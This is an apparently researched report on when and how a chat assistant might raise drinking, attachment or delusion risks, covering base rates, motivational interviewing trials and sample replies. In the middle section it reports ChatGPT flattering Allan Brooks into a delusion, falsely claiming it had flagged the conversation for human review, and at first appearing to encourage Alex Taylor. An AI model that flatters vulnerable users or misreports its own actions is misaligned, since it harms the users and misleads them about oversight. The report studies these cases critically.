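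Growing delusional conviction may not be evident in any single message. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts, and other explanations become harder to consider. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration and have not observed it. If they are right, the warning sign is a trend in which the user's claims get bigger, their doubts disappear, and they mention fewer people who disagree. To detect it, a system has to compare today's messages with those of two weeks ago.

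### How often a flag would be right

When a detector flags people for one of these patterns, the share who actually have the problem depends on the detector's accuracy and on how common the problem is (the base rate).

The best-known base rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It gives no equivalent figure for drinking. The table assumes that 20% of a group drink at hazardous levels, a round number that represents a common problem and is not a measurement of any assistant's users. It also assumes a very good detector, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The counts are per 100,000 users.

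| Pattern | People who have it | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (0.07%) | 70 | 63 | 7 | 999 | 6% |
| Heightened attachment (0.15%) | 150 | 135 | 15 | 999 | 12% |
| Hazardous drinking (assumed 20%) | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 96% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. For attachment, it correctly flags 135 of the 150 people who have the problem (90%) and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,850 who don't (1%), so about seven in eight of the people it flags don't have the problem. For even half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 740 unaffected people. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

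According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them still show heightened attachment, that is about 1.35 million people. The hypothetical detector would find 1.2 million of them and mistakenly flag another 9 million people.

The 0.15% is uncertain because it comes from OpenAI's own detection system, which has its own definitions and errors. The company warned that later measurements may not be comparable. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised it for not committing to regular updates and for not explaining why it left out categories such as substance abuse. But the conclusion would hold even if the true rate were three times as high, because fewer than three flags in ten would be right.

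The 96% for drinking depends much more on the assumptions, because real screening tools are less accurate than this detector. With AUDIT-C's published figures for women (sensitivity 0.66, specificity 0.94), 73% of flags would be right at the same base rate. With the figures for men (0.86 and 0.72), 43% would be. An assistant that guesses from vocabulary, late-night messages and requests for hangover cures would probably do worse than a questionnaire.

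Checking each message separately makes false flags even more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 messages in a week has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. This is the main argument for waiting for repeated signs. An assistant could respond to attachment only after two separate signs, each detected with the accuracy assumed above. If the two detections were independent, it would correctly flag about 122 people per 100,000 and wrongly flag about 10, so 92% of its flags would be right. Real signs are never that independent. A novelist drafting scenes about a man in love with his chatbot will produce the same misleading evidence every day for months.

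Unlike all these people, the example user stated an amount, so the assistant does not have to infer the drinking. If the statement is true, the drinking is hazardous. If it is unclear whether the user meant it, one question can usually settle that.

### Question, remark or silence

For attachment, the assumed detector wrongly flags about seven people for each person it flags correctly. A comment that presumes a problem is therefore worthwhile only if it does more than seven times as much good in a correct case as harm in a mistaken one, and no trials show that it does any good. By default, the assistant should say nothing about attachment when a flag is the only evidence. It can still change its own behaviour, for example by flattering less, because that does little harm when the flag is wrong.

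A question is reasonable if it would make sense to everyone who receives it. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the model ends its reply by asking what makes those conversations feel easier or better. The question works because the user raised the subject. It would be bizarre in reply to a request for a pasta recipe, even if the detector had flagged the user.

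Where flags are mostly right, as they might be for drinking, a short factual remark is defensible, though it won't help most of the people who get it. If the estimate from primary care held for an assistant's remark, which is optimistic, one in ten of the 18,000 correctly flagged people, or 1,800, would stop drinking heavily because of it. The remark would be true of the other 16,200 but make no difference to them, and it wouldn't apply to the 800 people flagged wrongly. It therefore has to be easy to ignore, which depends largely on its wording.

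On this reasoning, the assistant may comment on the example user's drinking, but only on what the user has said. It can state as fact that half a bottle a night is above the guideline. It would be guessing if it said that the user is dependent or missed work because of the wine, so it should keep those guesses to itself.

The threshold also depends on how serious the risk is. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, the same rate as for attachment. Most flags would again be wrong, but asking about suicide needlessly does far less harm than missing a case, so the assistant should ask.

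### Is there a teachable moment?

Clinicians use the term "teachable moment" for a time when a recent event has made a person more open to advice. Someone who has just broken a wrist falling over drunk has a reason to listen that they didn't have the week before. If this is right, an assistant should wait until something goes wrong before speaking.

The emergency department is the natural place to test the idea. Adams, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness and implementation of interventions for health promotion*, brought together 18 reviews of studies done there and in trauma units, 15 of them about alcohol. One of the reviews, covering 23 trials with 15,173 people, separated trials aimed at injured patients from trials that took emergency patients more generally. A teachable moment should favour the injured patients. In fact the conversation had a small effect on their drinking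 at six months and none at twelve, while in the other trials it had an effect at both points. This comparison is between different trials, which also differed in other ways, so it can't refute the idea. (Adams and colleagues are also inconsistent about the result for all 23 trials combined, with no effect in their table and a positive one at six months in their text.)

Another of the reviews suggests why the effect is hard to find. In all nine of its studies with a three-month follow-up, people were drinking less, but in only two had those who got the conversation cut down significantly more than those who did not. At twelve months, four of 14 studies found a significant difference in favour of the conversation. Perhaps people decide to cut down because of the accident itself, and a conversation adds little. If so, the accident does make people ready to change, but they don't need a counsellor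 to do it. Regression to the mean would produce the same results, and these studies can't distinguish the two explanations.

The interventions in a third review in the collection are closer in length to an assistant's remark. The review covered 13 trials of interventions that took ten minutes or less or used technology. Six trials found a significant drop in how much people drank and three found a drop in binge drinking, but none found that people drank less often.

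An intervention may also lose little of its effect if it comes later. In one study, patients with alcohol problems had no conversation in the hospital but were sent a letter after they went home. More of them started treatment within six months than patients who got nothing. One study is thin support, and starting treatment is not the same as drinking less. Still, a designer has little reason to make an assistant speak up just because the user has had a bad day.

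A bad day can also be a poor time to intervene because the user may lack receptivity, meaning the time and attention for a message right now. Receptivity is separate from motivation. Someone who is late for work and needs an email written in the next two minutes may be unusually motivated to drink less but unable to think about it just then.

A micro-randomised trial could measure how much the timing of a prompt matters. In this design, software decides at random, at many different moments, whether to show a person a prompt, and researchers compare what happens after each prompt with what happens when none is shown. They would have to measure later drinking. Whether the user answers is easier to record, but a prompt shown when the user is likely to answer may not reduce their drinking.

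### Four moments for the example user

Speaking at the first sign would mean responding to the message about the wine, since the request for sleep tips showed no sign of risk. The user has already asked about sleep, which alcohol disrupts, so a sentence about the wine also helps with their request and is less of an intrusion. The drawback is that the assistant has only one statement to go on. This would be more serious if the user had mentioned a single evening, but "every night" describes a habit.

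The best time to raise drinking is probably when the user mentions a cost of it, which has not yet happened in this example. The missed morning is a cost, but the user has not attributed it to drinking. The assistant would have to make that connection itself, and a user who had in fact been up with a sick child would reasonably feel accused. If the request had said "I overdid it again last night", the assistant would only have to respond to the user's own words.

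Waiting for a natural pause works well in a clinic, where the nurse can see that the patient is in no hurry. In a chat, the assistant usually can't send the first message, and it can't tell whether a silent user has paused or left. The only pause it can detect is a message such as "thanks, that's perfect". Many people never send one, so an assistant that waits for a pause will often say nothing.

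The last option is to write the email first and put the remark below it in the same reply. The user can then copy the email without reading further. Unlike putting the remark first, this doesn't make the help appear to depend on listening to advice. But a user making this request is probably hurried and possibly embarrassed, and a remark about wine mentioned in an earlier conversation may come as a shock.

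The best time to raise the subject with this user is therefore in reply to the message about the wine, after answering whatever the user asked. If the assistant said nothing then, it should write the email and not raise the subject until the user mentions drinking again. If there are signs of immediate danger, however, it should respond to them right away. These preferences come from reasoning about the situation, since the emergency department trials did not compare moments like these.

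### When nobody interrupts

Saying nothing can also do severe harm. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, over around three weeks by Nolan's account and nearly a month by others, or 10 to 14 hours a day. Time spent is a weak signal of risk within the ordinary range, but this much use leaves little time for sleep, work or other people.

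Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that Adler ran it through classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories) that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. The classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

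Adler applied these classifiers after the event, and there is no evidence that OpenAI was running them on the conversation at the time. He told Nolan that OpenAI had tools capable of detecting the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". So OpenAI could have noticed the problem, which is a less serious charge than seeing a warning and ignoring it. The percentages would also be more informative alongside the rates for ordinary conversations, because a model that agrees with everybody would score high even with users who are well.

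The classifiers judged the assistant's messages, not the man's. A developer that monitors its product this way doesn't have to diagnose anyone, and it can respond to a flag by making the assistant less flattering, which does no harm if the flag is wrong. This approach avoids much of the base-rate problem and looks like the better place to start for delusional conviction.

When Brooks finally realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told him it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was awaiting human review. None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm, and they replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. An assistant that raises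 a concern must not falsely claim that somebody is watching over the user.

OpenAI told Nolan that these conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and begun encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions.

Nolan describes a second fatal case. Alex Taylor, who was 35 and had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. Its first replies appeared to encourage him. Its safety filters then took effect and it urged him to get help, but the police shot him dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. Urging him to get help was the right response to an emergency, but a much smaller intervention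 might have had a chance in the weeks before.

Neither case shows that a well-timed comment would have prevented the harm, only that it might have. ChatGPT encouraged both men, so the cases mainly show the harm that encouragement can do. The closest evidence that a comment could help is that Brooks took his theory to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which helped him see through it. But he had sought out that opinion himself.

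### Memory and privacy

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes one way for an assistant to keep track of warning signs across conversations. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter for safety later. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not drinking, gambling or attachment to the assistant.

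In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult cases, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users comparing everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. A mistaken note is worse than a mistaken reply because it can affect every later conversation that draws on it, and the user may never get the chance to see and correct it.

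Li and colleagues add that details people share for separate tasks become more revealing when a system combines them. The example user mentioned bad sleep, nightly wine and an absence from work to the assistant for three different reasons. Combined, these details become a note about a possible drinking problem that is affecting the user's job. The user never wrote that, might strongly dispute it, and would not want an employer or a partner with access to the account to find it.

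This burden falls on everyone the system monitors, including the large majority who have no problem to detect. It is easier to justify for suicide, where a missed sign can be fatal, than for drinking, where a remark is likely to do little. OpenAI's narrow scope is therefore sensible, even though ChatGPT will miss some problems that develop slowly.

For most risky patterns, an assistant doesn't need to keep hidden records about the user. It can use the current conversation and any memory that the user has switched on and can read and delete. It should not record its own conclusions about the user's health. With these limits, it will sometimes fail to connect the sleep, the wine and the email. That is one more reason to respond when the user first mentions the wine, because the information it needs is then in the conversation and it doesn't have to store anything.

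## Raising a concern without confrontation

When a user mentions drinking half a bottle of wine every night, pointing out the problem can backfire. Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing (MI) call the urge to correct people the righting reflex, and they learn to hold it back. Many people who drink that much have reasons both to cut down and to carry on. If the counsellor argues for cutting down, the person is left to argue for carrying on, and may end up more convinced of it than before.

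Training doesn't remove the reflex to give information instead of asking about a person's concerns. Fisher, Grube and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the implementation of a novel approach to alcohol screening*, sent people with invented drinking histories and hidden recorders into clinic waiting rooms in Zacatecas, Mexico, where health educators approached them. The educators had received 20 hours of training and about three months of close supervision. In 71 recorded conversations, they were attentive and gave general information about the risks of alcohol, but they much less often explored the person's own concerns or helped make a plan.

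Language models also tend to say too much. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) had three models write the counsellor's lines for real motivational interviewing sessions. The models' median line lengths ranged from 27 to 46 words, while the psychiatrist's median was 7.

### What happened when counsellors confronted people

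American addiction treatment once made the righting reflex a method. White and Miller (2007), in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, trace this largely to Synanon, a community of former addicts that Charles Dederich founded in California in 1958. Its members attacked and ridiculed one another in group sessions meant to break down their defences. The theory was that addicts are in denial and only force can get them out of it. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American programmes had copied Synanon. At Hazelden, a well-known treatment centre in Minnesota, patients took turns in a "hot seat" while the others assessed them against a list of 23 traits, 22 of which were character defects. Hazelden publicly gave up the method in 1985.

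White and Miller reviewed four decades of research and found no clinical trial that showed a benefit from confrontational counselling. Most trials showed no difference, but a few showed harm. In one, patients dropped out of a confrontational group four times as often as out of a behavioural one. Another randomised 137 older veterans to two inpatient programmes. A year later, abstinence was more than twice as common among those from the programme with empathic staff as among those from the one that confronted patients with their failures. White and Miller think the method lasted so long because it seemed to confirm itself. People defend themselves when accused, and the counsellor takes this for denial and pushes harder.

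Miller invented MI, so he is not a neutral judge of its rival. Synanon is also very different from a polite warning in a chat window. A closer comparison is a small experiment by Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups and offered them all a two-session check-up. In one group, the counsellor gave feedback on the person's drinking, argued for change and challenged any resistance. In another, the counsellor gave the feedback while listening and drawing out the person's own concerns. The third group waited for the check-up. The same counsellors delivered both styles, so the results don't just reflect who was the better counsellor.

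The confrontational style produced significantly more resistance than the listening style. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) reports that the listening group voiced about twice as much change talk (arguments for changing) and half as much resistance. The effect on drinking is far less certain. White and Miller report that drinking fell by 69% with the listening style and 41% with the confrontational one, but each group had only about 14 people, so chance could explain the difference.

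The experiment's best-known result is a correlation of 0.65 between how much the counsellor confronted a person and how much that person drank a year later. But counsellors may have confronted the heaviest or most stubborn drinkers the most, so the experiment doesn't show that confrontation makes people drink more, though it does show that confrontation provokes resistance. The two check-up groups together cut down their drinking more than the group that waited, and blunt feedback may well have been better than none.

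Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, come closer to isolating the cause of resistance. They first coded videotapes of therapy sessions and found that clients were more likely to resist just after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely to just after the therapist supported them or made it easier for them to talk. In a second study, therapists alternated between periods with and without teaching and confronting the same client (an ABAB design). Clients resisted more during the periods of teaching and confronting. Since each client served as their own comparison, differences between clients can't explain the result. However, the studies only measured what clients did in the session, not whether they later changed.

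The result for teaching matters more to a designer than the result for confrontation, because few assistants insult their users but nearly all explain things at length. The study's subtitle calls the teaching result a paradox, since a therapist who never teaches isn't much use. The practical compromise is to teach very little at a time and find out how the person responds.

### The moves

MI replaces the correction with a handful of moves that a designer can write into an assistant's instructions. Suppose the example user's message about the wine reads: "I'm still waking up at 3. I have half a bottle of wine every night so getting to sleep is fine, it's staying asleep. Is magnesium worth trying?" The moves, with a sample line for each, are:

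1. Answer the request first. "Magnesium is safe for most people, but there isn't much evidence that it helps with sleep."
2. Ask permission. "Something else in your message might explain the waking. Do you want to hear it?"
3. Elicit, provide, elicit: ask what the person already knows, offer one fact, and ask what they make of it. "What have you heard about wine and sleep?" After the answer: "Alcohol helps people drop off, but it makes sleep lighter later in the night. Does that fit with your nights?"
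4. Reflect, which means saying back what the person seems to mean, as a statement and without judging it. "Getting to sleep is easy, and it's the second half of the night that's wearing you out."
5. Affirm something the person has really done. "You've kept looking for a fix instead of putting up with it."
6. Say that the choice is theirs. "Whether you change anything is up to you."

Asking permission before giving information or advice is standard in motivational interviewing (MI), the method Miller and Rollnick developed. Researchers who code recorded sessions class unsolicited advice as inconsistent with MI, along with warnings and confrontations. In a chat, though, asking permission uses up a turn, and many users won't answer. If a fact helps answer the user's own question, such as how alcohol affects sleep when the user has asked about sleep, the assistant can treat the question as permission.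 It should still ask before moving on to the drinking itself, for example to weekly units or liver disease.

A message that used all six moves would be long and rather ingratiating. An opening message needs only the answer, one fact and one question. The other moves can wait until the user has said something to reflect or affirm.

The direction of a question makes a large difference to whether people argue for or against change. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyses 66 MI sessions with people who had schizophrenia, statement by statement. When the therapist asked about reasons for not taking medication, the patient's next statement was sustain talk (an argument against change) 58% of the time and change talk (an argument for it) 8% of the time. After a question that covered both sides, sustain talk followed 19% of the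 time and change talk 36%. If drinkers respond similarly, "What do you like about the wine?" will mostly lead them to defend the wine, and "What would be different if you slept through?" is the better question.

Affirmations and reminders that the choice was the patient's didn't produce change talk in those sessions. About nine times in ten, the patient's next statement was neutral. These statements may still be worth including, because a neutral reply is better than an argument, but a designer shouldn't expect them to motivate anyone. An affirmation also has to be true, and an assistant that congratulates people on their honesty whenever they mention alcohol is only flattering them.

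### Reading the reply

Miller and Rose list desire, ability, reasons, need and commitment as kinds of change talk. Sustain talk has the same kinds, but in favor of not changing. The table gives some things the example user might write, with a possible answer to each.

| The user writes | Kind of talk | The assistant can answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd probably sleep better without it." | Change talk (reason) | "What would better sleep make easier?" |
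| "I did a month off in January." | Change talk (ability) | "So you've done it before. What helped?" |
| "I'm keeping it to weekends from now on." | Change talk (commitment) | "Would it help to plan the first week?" |
| "It's the only thing that switches my brain off." | Sustain talk (need) | "It does a job for you after work." |
| "I should cut down, but work is mad at the moment." | Both | "Work makes this a hard time, and part of you wants to cut down." |
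| "Half a bottle is nothing." | Sustain talk | "It doesn't feel like much to you. For what it's worth, it's over twice the UK guideline if it's every night." |

An assistant usually responds to change talk by asking for more of it, and to sustain talk by showing that it has understood, without pursuing it further. When a message contains both, the reflection ends on the change talk, because counsellors expect people to carry on from whatever came last. The last row is an exception to leaving sustain talk alone. Although reflecting a belief is different from agreeing with it, an assistant that only reflected "half a bottle is nothing" could seem to confirm a factual mistake. It should correct the mistake once, in one sentence, and not repeat the correction if the user disagrees.

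Sustain talk can be hard to recognise when it takes the form of a complaint about changing. *A Change Talk Model for Abstinence*, which used an automatic classifier on text from an online chat meeting for gamblers, gives the example "Since I stopped gambling, I've become more irritable". This counts as sustain talk even though the person has stopped. An assistant that replied with congratulations would overlook the complaint.

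When a user gets irritated, the assistant should change its approach. In Miller and Rollnick's method, motivational interviewing (MI), counsellors treat resistance as feedback on what they are doing and adjust. If the user snaps "I didn't ask for a lecture", the assistant can say "You're right, you asked about magnesium" and go back to magnesium. Explaining that it only meant to help would continue the lecture. Miller and Rose cite a study in which clients high in anger and reactance (the urge to resist pressure) did poorly with counsellors whose behaviour was inconsistent with MI, so persistence may work worst with the users who get annoyed.

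### When to offer a plan and when to stop

A plan offered too early can undo what the conversation has achieved. Resnicow and McMaster (2012), in *Motivational Interviewing: moving from why to how with autonomy support*, call the timing of the plan a key challenge for MI practitioners. The most detailed evidence on timing comes from a trial in which adding MI to drug treatment had failed to help. Miller and Rose report that the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein used the trial's recordings to rate how strongly clients committed to abstinence in each tenth of the session.

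Commitment rose steadily among the 72% of clients who later did well, but fell at two points among those who did badly. The first fall began when the counsellor presented feedback on the client's drug use, and the second came in the last tenth of the session, when the counsellor asked for a plan. The trial's manual, which Miller had written himself, required both steps within the session, whether or not the client was ready. The two groups had started with similar drug use and motivation, so the timing of these steps is a plausible cause. But some of the clients who did badly may never have intended to stop, and asking them for a commitment may only have revealed that.

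A fixed sequence in an assistant's instructions would have the same weakness as Miller's manual. *Systematic and Meta-Analyses of Research on Motivational Interviewing* (2026), a bibliography Miller maintains, includes a 2005 meta-analysis of 72 trials that found larger effects when counsellors were not following a manual. The trials also differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with this weakness.

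A workable rule is to offer a plan only when the user asks how to change or says they are going to. "I suppose I should" isn't enough. In Amrhein's data, commitment that grew during the session predicted abstinence, but people who promised a lot at the start were not especially likely to change. In a chat, a quick "yeah, I'll cut down" may just be a way to get the assistant to drop the subject.

The assistant should drop the subject as soon as the user says no, changes the subject or doesn't answer the question. In a clinic, silence might mean that the patient is thinking, but if a chat assistant mentions wine and the user replies only about magnesium, the user has either decided not to respond to the sentence about wine or not read it. Repeating it would be a mistake in the first case and of little use in the second.

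### Does the talk cause the change?

The theory behind these rules is that the counsellor's style affects what people say, which in turn affects what they do. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* explains the second effect with the hypothesis that people find an argument more persuasive when they hear themselves make it than when they hear it from somebody else. Researchers test the theory by counting each kind of statement in recorded sessions and correlating the counts with later behaviour.

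Two meta-analyses pool these correlations. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) covered 12 studies with 1,004 people. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) covered 36 studies with 3,025 people, most of whom were not seeking treatment. In the table, "MI skills" means behaviour such as open questions, reflections and affirmations, and "non-MI behaviour" means confrontations, warnings and unsolicited advice. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

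| Relationship | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| More MI skills, more change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| More MI skills, more sustain talk | 0.10* | 0.40 |
| More non-MI behaviour, less change talk | 0.17 | no clear link* |
| More non-MI behaviour, more sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| More change talk, better outcome | 0.06* | 0.01* |
| More sustain talk, worse outcome | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Sustain talk predicted worse outcomes in both analyses, while the amount of change talk did not predict outcomes in either. In a study of 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents, sustain talk about not wanting or not being able to change came up less than once every five minutes, but it strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later.

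The first link only partly fits the theory. MI skills were associated with more change talk, but also with more sustain talk, which they are supposed to reduce. This is partly because longer sessions contain more of everything, so Magill and colleagues also looked at proportions in the 2018 analysis. Counsellors who used a higher proportion of MI skills heard a higher proportion of change talk (a correlation of 0.11), and people with a higher proportion of change talk later had less of the risky behaviour (0.16). Both links hold in this form, but they are weak. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate of about 0.02 for the association between counsellor skill and outcome that runs through talk.

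Romano and Peters (2016) read the evidence differently. In *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing*, they reviewed 37 studies and concluded that language in favour of change was consistently related to good outcomes. But they relied on published results, and researchers tend to publish significant correlations. Magill and colleagues got data directly from the researchers for 34 of the 36 samples in their 2018 analysis, so their near-zero result for change talk is more believable. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* reports a trial with harmful drinkers in Goa, India, which also found that less talk against change mattered for later drinking and more talk in favour of it did not. The paper suggests that change talk may matter only with experienced counsellors and more severe drinking problems, and the trial had few of either.

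None of these correlations shows that the talk changes behaviour. Someone who has no intention of drinking less will say so and keep drinking, and would have done the same without the conversation. Miller and Rose doubt that chanting "I will change" a hundred times would change anyone, and suggest that voicing commitment may instead be a sign of a private decision already made. Clients can also influence counsellors. *A functional analysis of resistance during parent training therapy*, which reviews studies from the Oregon Social Learning Center, reports that therapists' efforts to intervene provoked resistance from parents, which then changed how the therapists behaved.

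The Washington trial of MI for drug use found no benefit over a handout, even though counsellors heard plenty of arguments for change. Magill and colleagues' 2018 analysis includes 70 people from the trial, and among them MI skills correlated with change talk at 0.60, higher than the average.

Warmth is no better established as the explanation. In an early study that White and Miller describe, nine counsellors delivered the same behaviour therapy to problem drinkers, and supervisors ranked them for empathy. Every client of two of the three most empathic counsellors improved, while 75% of clients of the least empathic did not. But across 21 samples in the 2018 analysis, empathy had no clear relationship with outcome. The counsellors in those samples averaged 4.3 out of 5 for empathy, so there may have been too few with low empathy to show a difference. Technique may add something to warmth,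 since in a randomised trial that Miller and Rose cite, a form of MI with feedback reduced heavy drinking more than purely non-directive counselling did.

For a designer, the case for not provoking sustain talk is stronger than the case for pursuing change talk. Experiments show that confrontation and teaching provoke resistance, and the correlations suggest that arguments against change are at least a bad sign. An assistant that fished for reasons to cut down would be acting on the weakest part of the theory, and a developer that counted change talk as success could be measuring nothing of value. (Whether steering people's talk in this way is manipulative is a separate question.)

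### Three replies to the same message

The user has written about waking at 3, the half bottle and the magnesium. An assistant might plausibly give any of the replies below, and the user's answers are guesses.

A warning might read: "Drinking half a bottle of wine every night is dangerous and can be a sign of alcohol dependence. You need to cut down. Magnesium won't fix this." The first sentence brings up a diagnosis the user has given no evidence for. The second is unsolicited advice phrased as an order. The third touches on the user's question only to dismiss it.

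The user might answer, "It's half a bottle, not a crate. Everyone I know drinks that. I asked about magnesium." The first two sentences are sustain talk, which the user had no reason to produce until the assistant accused them of something. The last is a fair complaint. If the assistant replies, "I understand this is hard to hear, but many people underestimate their drinking", it has started the cycle White and Miller describe by treating an ordinary defence as a symptom.

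A reply that simply adds a helpline might read: "Magnesium is safe for most people, but there isn't much evidence that it helps with sleep. If you are struggling with alcohol, help is available from your local alcohol helpline." This reply answers the question first and accuses nobody. But the user hasn't said that they are struggling, so the second sentence seems meant for somebody else. The reply also leaves out the one fact useful to this user, that the wine may be waking them.

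The user probably answers "ok thanks", which closes the subject. The line does little harm and probably little good. It would be right for a user who had asked where to get help.

An MI-style opening could be four sentences long:

| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Magnesium is safe for most people, but there isn't much evidence that it helps with sleep." | Answers the request first. |
| "The wine might be part of it: alcohol helps you drop off, then makes sleep lighter later in the night." | Provides one fact, which bears on the user's own question. "Might" is accurate, since people wake at 3 for many reasons. |
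| "Have you ever noticed a difference on a night without it?" | Elicits the user's own evidence. It doesn't ask for a defence of the wine, and "no" is an easy answer. |
| "If not, I can suggest some other things to try for the waking." | Leaves the choice with the user and offers help that has nothing to do with alcohol. |

The reply doesn't mention units, guidelines or dependence. At 60 words it is still much longer than a counsellor's typical line, but it also has to answer a question. Nobody has tested this wording, and its advantages over the warning are inferred from the experiments with counsellors.

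### If the user is interested

Suppose the user answers, "Actually I slept through at my sister's and we didn't drink that night. Is half a bottle a lot?" The first sentence is change talk, because it gives a reason to drink less. By asking the question, the user gives the assistant permission to discuss the amount, which it didn't have before.

The assistant replies, "Drinking that every night comes to about 33 units a week. The UK guideline is no more than 14. Is that more than you expected?" This reply repeats the provide and elicit steps, making one comparison without drawing conclusions about the user.

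"Yes, a lot more," the user writes. "But it's how I switch off after work." Surprise and sustain talk often occur together. The assistant reflects both: "It's how you switch off, and it's also a lot more than you thought." It resists the temptation to argue with the sustain talk by listing better ways to relax. It also doesn't ask a question, so the user can respond to either part or neither.

The user replies to the second half, "I could probably do a couple of nights off. Any tips?" The user has expressed an ability to cut back and asked for a plan, so the assistant can now offer one. It first asks whether the user ever feels shaky or sweaty without a drink, because people who are dependent on alcohol can become seriously ill if they stop suddenly.

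If the answer is no, the assistant can ask, "Which two nights would be easiest? And what could you do at the time you'd normally pour a glass?" The user chooses the nights and the substitute because they know their own week. Two nights off would cut their drinking by about 76 g of alcohol a week, nearly four times the average reduction in the trials, if they kept to the plan and didn't drink more on the other five. They would still be drinking about 24 units a week.

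### If the user says "not your business"

A user might answer the same opening with, "My drinking is not your business. Just tell me about magnesium." The assistant should reply, "Fair enough, that's up to you. People usually take magnesium in the evening, and anyone with kidney disease should check with a doctor first."

In its first sentence, the assistant accepts the user's refusal to discuss the concern, without sulking or apologising at length. In the second, it returns to the user's request and answers more fully than before, so that the user loses nothing by refusing. It leaves out a parting statistic, a helpline number and any offer to talk "whenever you're ready", because each would raise the subject again while the assistant claimed to be dropping it.

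The assistant also shouldn't draw any conclusions from the refusal. White and Miller point out that defensiveness is a normal response to feeling accused, and studies of people in alcohol treatment have found no characteristic pattern of denial. A user who drinks very little could object just as sharply to a stranger's question about wine. If this user comes back a week later and asks for an email to excuse a missed morning at work, the assistant should write it without bringing up the wine.

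## How long and how often to speak

The opening suggested for the example user is 60 words long. A designer could make it longer, or have the assistant bring up the wine again another day. Both would change the dose, which here means the length and number of contacts. Researchers have tested length fairly well and repetition much less.

### Under a minute

The closest clinical match to a one-line comment is EASY, the Japanese trial of an ultra-brief intervention. In the summer of 2023, So and colleagues had staff at 40 primary care clinics hand out a health questionnaire that mixed AUDIT-C with questions about diet and smoking, to keep patients from guessing that the subject was alcohol. The 1,133 patients who scored as hazardous drinkers entered the trial. At the 21 clinics randomly assigned to the intervention, the doctor gave 531 patients a short message and a leaflet at the end of the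 appointment. At the other 19, the doctor never saw the answers, and 602 patients got their usual care.

The doctor addressed the patient by name, said "you might drink too much", and recommended that they work out how much they drank. The doctor then said the leaflet would help, they could easily start on its suggestions that day, and it would be good to hear their thoughts at the next visit. The leaflet explained standard drinks, the risks of heavy drinking and some ways to cut down. The doctors' only training was a video and a sheet of instructions.

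After 24 weeks, patients who had received the intervention were drinking 1,047 g of alcohol per four weeks, and the others were drinking 1,019 g (Hedges' g = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). The result was similar at 12 weeks (g = 0.04), and the heaviest drinkers did no better than the rest.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.25, and the interval excludes anything near that. The result in grams is less decisive because people's drinking varies so widely. That interval runs from 150 g less per four weeks to 205 g more. A reduction of 150 g is about 37 g a week, nearly twice the average effect of a full brief intervention. So EASY provides no evidence that a one-minute message works, but it can't exclude a benefit as large as that of a longer conversation.

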